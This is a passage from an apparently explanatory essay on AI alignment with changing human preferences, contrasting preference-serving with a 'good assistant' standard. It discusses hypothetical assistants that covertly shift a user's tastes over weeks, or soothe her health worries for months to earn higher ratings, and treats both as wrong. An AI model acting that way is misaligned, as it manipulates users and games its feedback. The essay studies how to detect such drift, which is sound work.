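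Critics reply that people in such situations often put up with them without preferring them, because they know of nothing better, and would choose differently if they had other options. The critics' remedy is to offer people information and options, then respect what they choose. The critics add that someone who really has acquired a taste for a hard life may still be better off if that taste is satisfied.

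Treating every adapted preference as a failure of reasoning would also be presumptuous. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often thought she had adapted to her situation and tended to see her attitude as rational, free and true to her identity. Their opinion doesn't prove them right, but an assistant that overruled such a woman would be acting on a view of her that many people reject.

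Some philosophers hold that creating a desire and then satisfying it does no good, because all that matters is avoiding unmet desires. By that standard, persuading the traveller to love beaches and then sending her to one is no better than sending her to the museum. Others object mainly to hidden influence. They would distinguish someone who asks her assistant to help her enjoy beaches from someone who never notices that it has been trying to change her tastes for weeks.

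### Judging the assistant's conduct

If preferences change, depend on circumstances and can result from oppression or addiction, then "do what the user prefers" is not a complete instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first consider a modest change, serving the preferences a person would have with more information and reflection. This works when people change their minds because they learn something, such as that the museum is closed. It gives no answer when the old and new tastes are both fully informed, as with the museum and the beach.

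They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe as follows:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one situation carries over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard and some options can't be ranked. It helps the person to make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best.
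- It respects the person's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people too, and may refuse to help harm them.

Under this standard, a developer can object to the assistant's weeks of unrequested persuasion without deciding whether the right score for the traveller's trip is 3 or 9. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train systems roughly in this way, since people who compare chatbot replies usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful the replies are and don't report what they personally want. Developers could extend this by training assistants on people's judgements of how a good assistant behaves.

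One reason to defer to users is that they know their own circumstances. The traveller knows her father, her budget and what she hopes to get from the week, and she has to live with the result. Whoever writes the standard for a good assistant knows none of this and may mistake an unusual preference for a bad one. A company that writes the standard also has commercial reasons to favour some kinds of influence over others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on the standards, but that process would have its own disagreements. The ban on manipulation also requires someone to decide which influence is acceptable, and Carroll and colleagues found no formula for deciding.

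An example from Carroll and colleagues shows where the two approaches conflict. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Deferring to her preferences doesn't settle which request counts. Deferring to her current choice would at least be simple and would leave Alice in charge. A good human assistant would probably remind her of her earlier instruction, ask whether she had changed her mind, and order the burger if she insisted. Under either approach, it would be wrong for the assistant to spend months soothing her worries about her health because she gave higher ratings when relaxed.

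The disagreement matters less for short, ordinary tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single numerical reward can work where people are willing to trade their values against each other, such as in travel planning. They also agree that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences. Their standards concern how it should help, so the traveller can still decide between the museum and the beach. The standards matter more when the same assistant advises her for years, because its influence can build up.

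Judging conduct can miss influence that builds up through messages that each look harmless. A reviewer who read any single reply from the month of personal conversations might see only kindness. To detect a gradual shift, a developer could again compare two random groups, one with the usual assistant and one with a version that only carries out bookings. This time, the developer would ask users about their tastes before they start and a year later, and would also need to ask at the start whether they wanted help finding new things to enjoy. If users of the usual assistant drift towards beaches while the other group doesn't, the first answers would show which of them had wanted that help.
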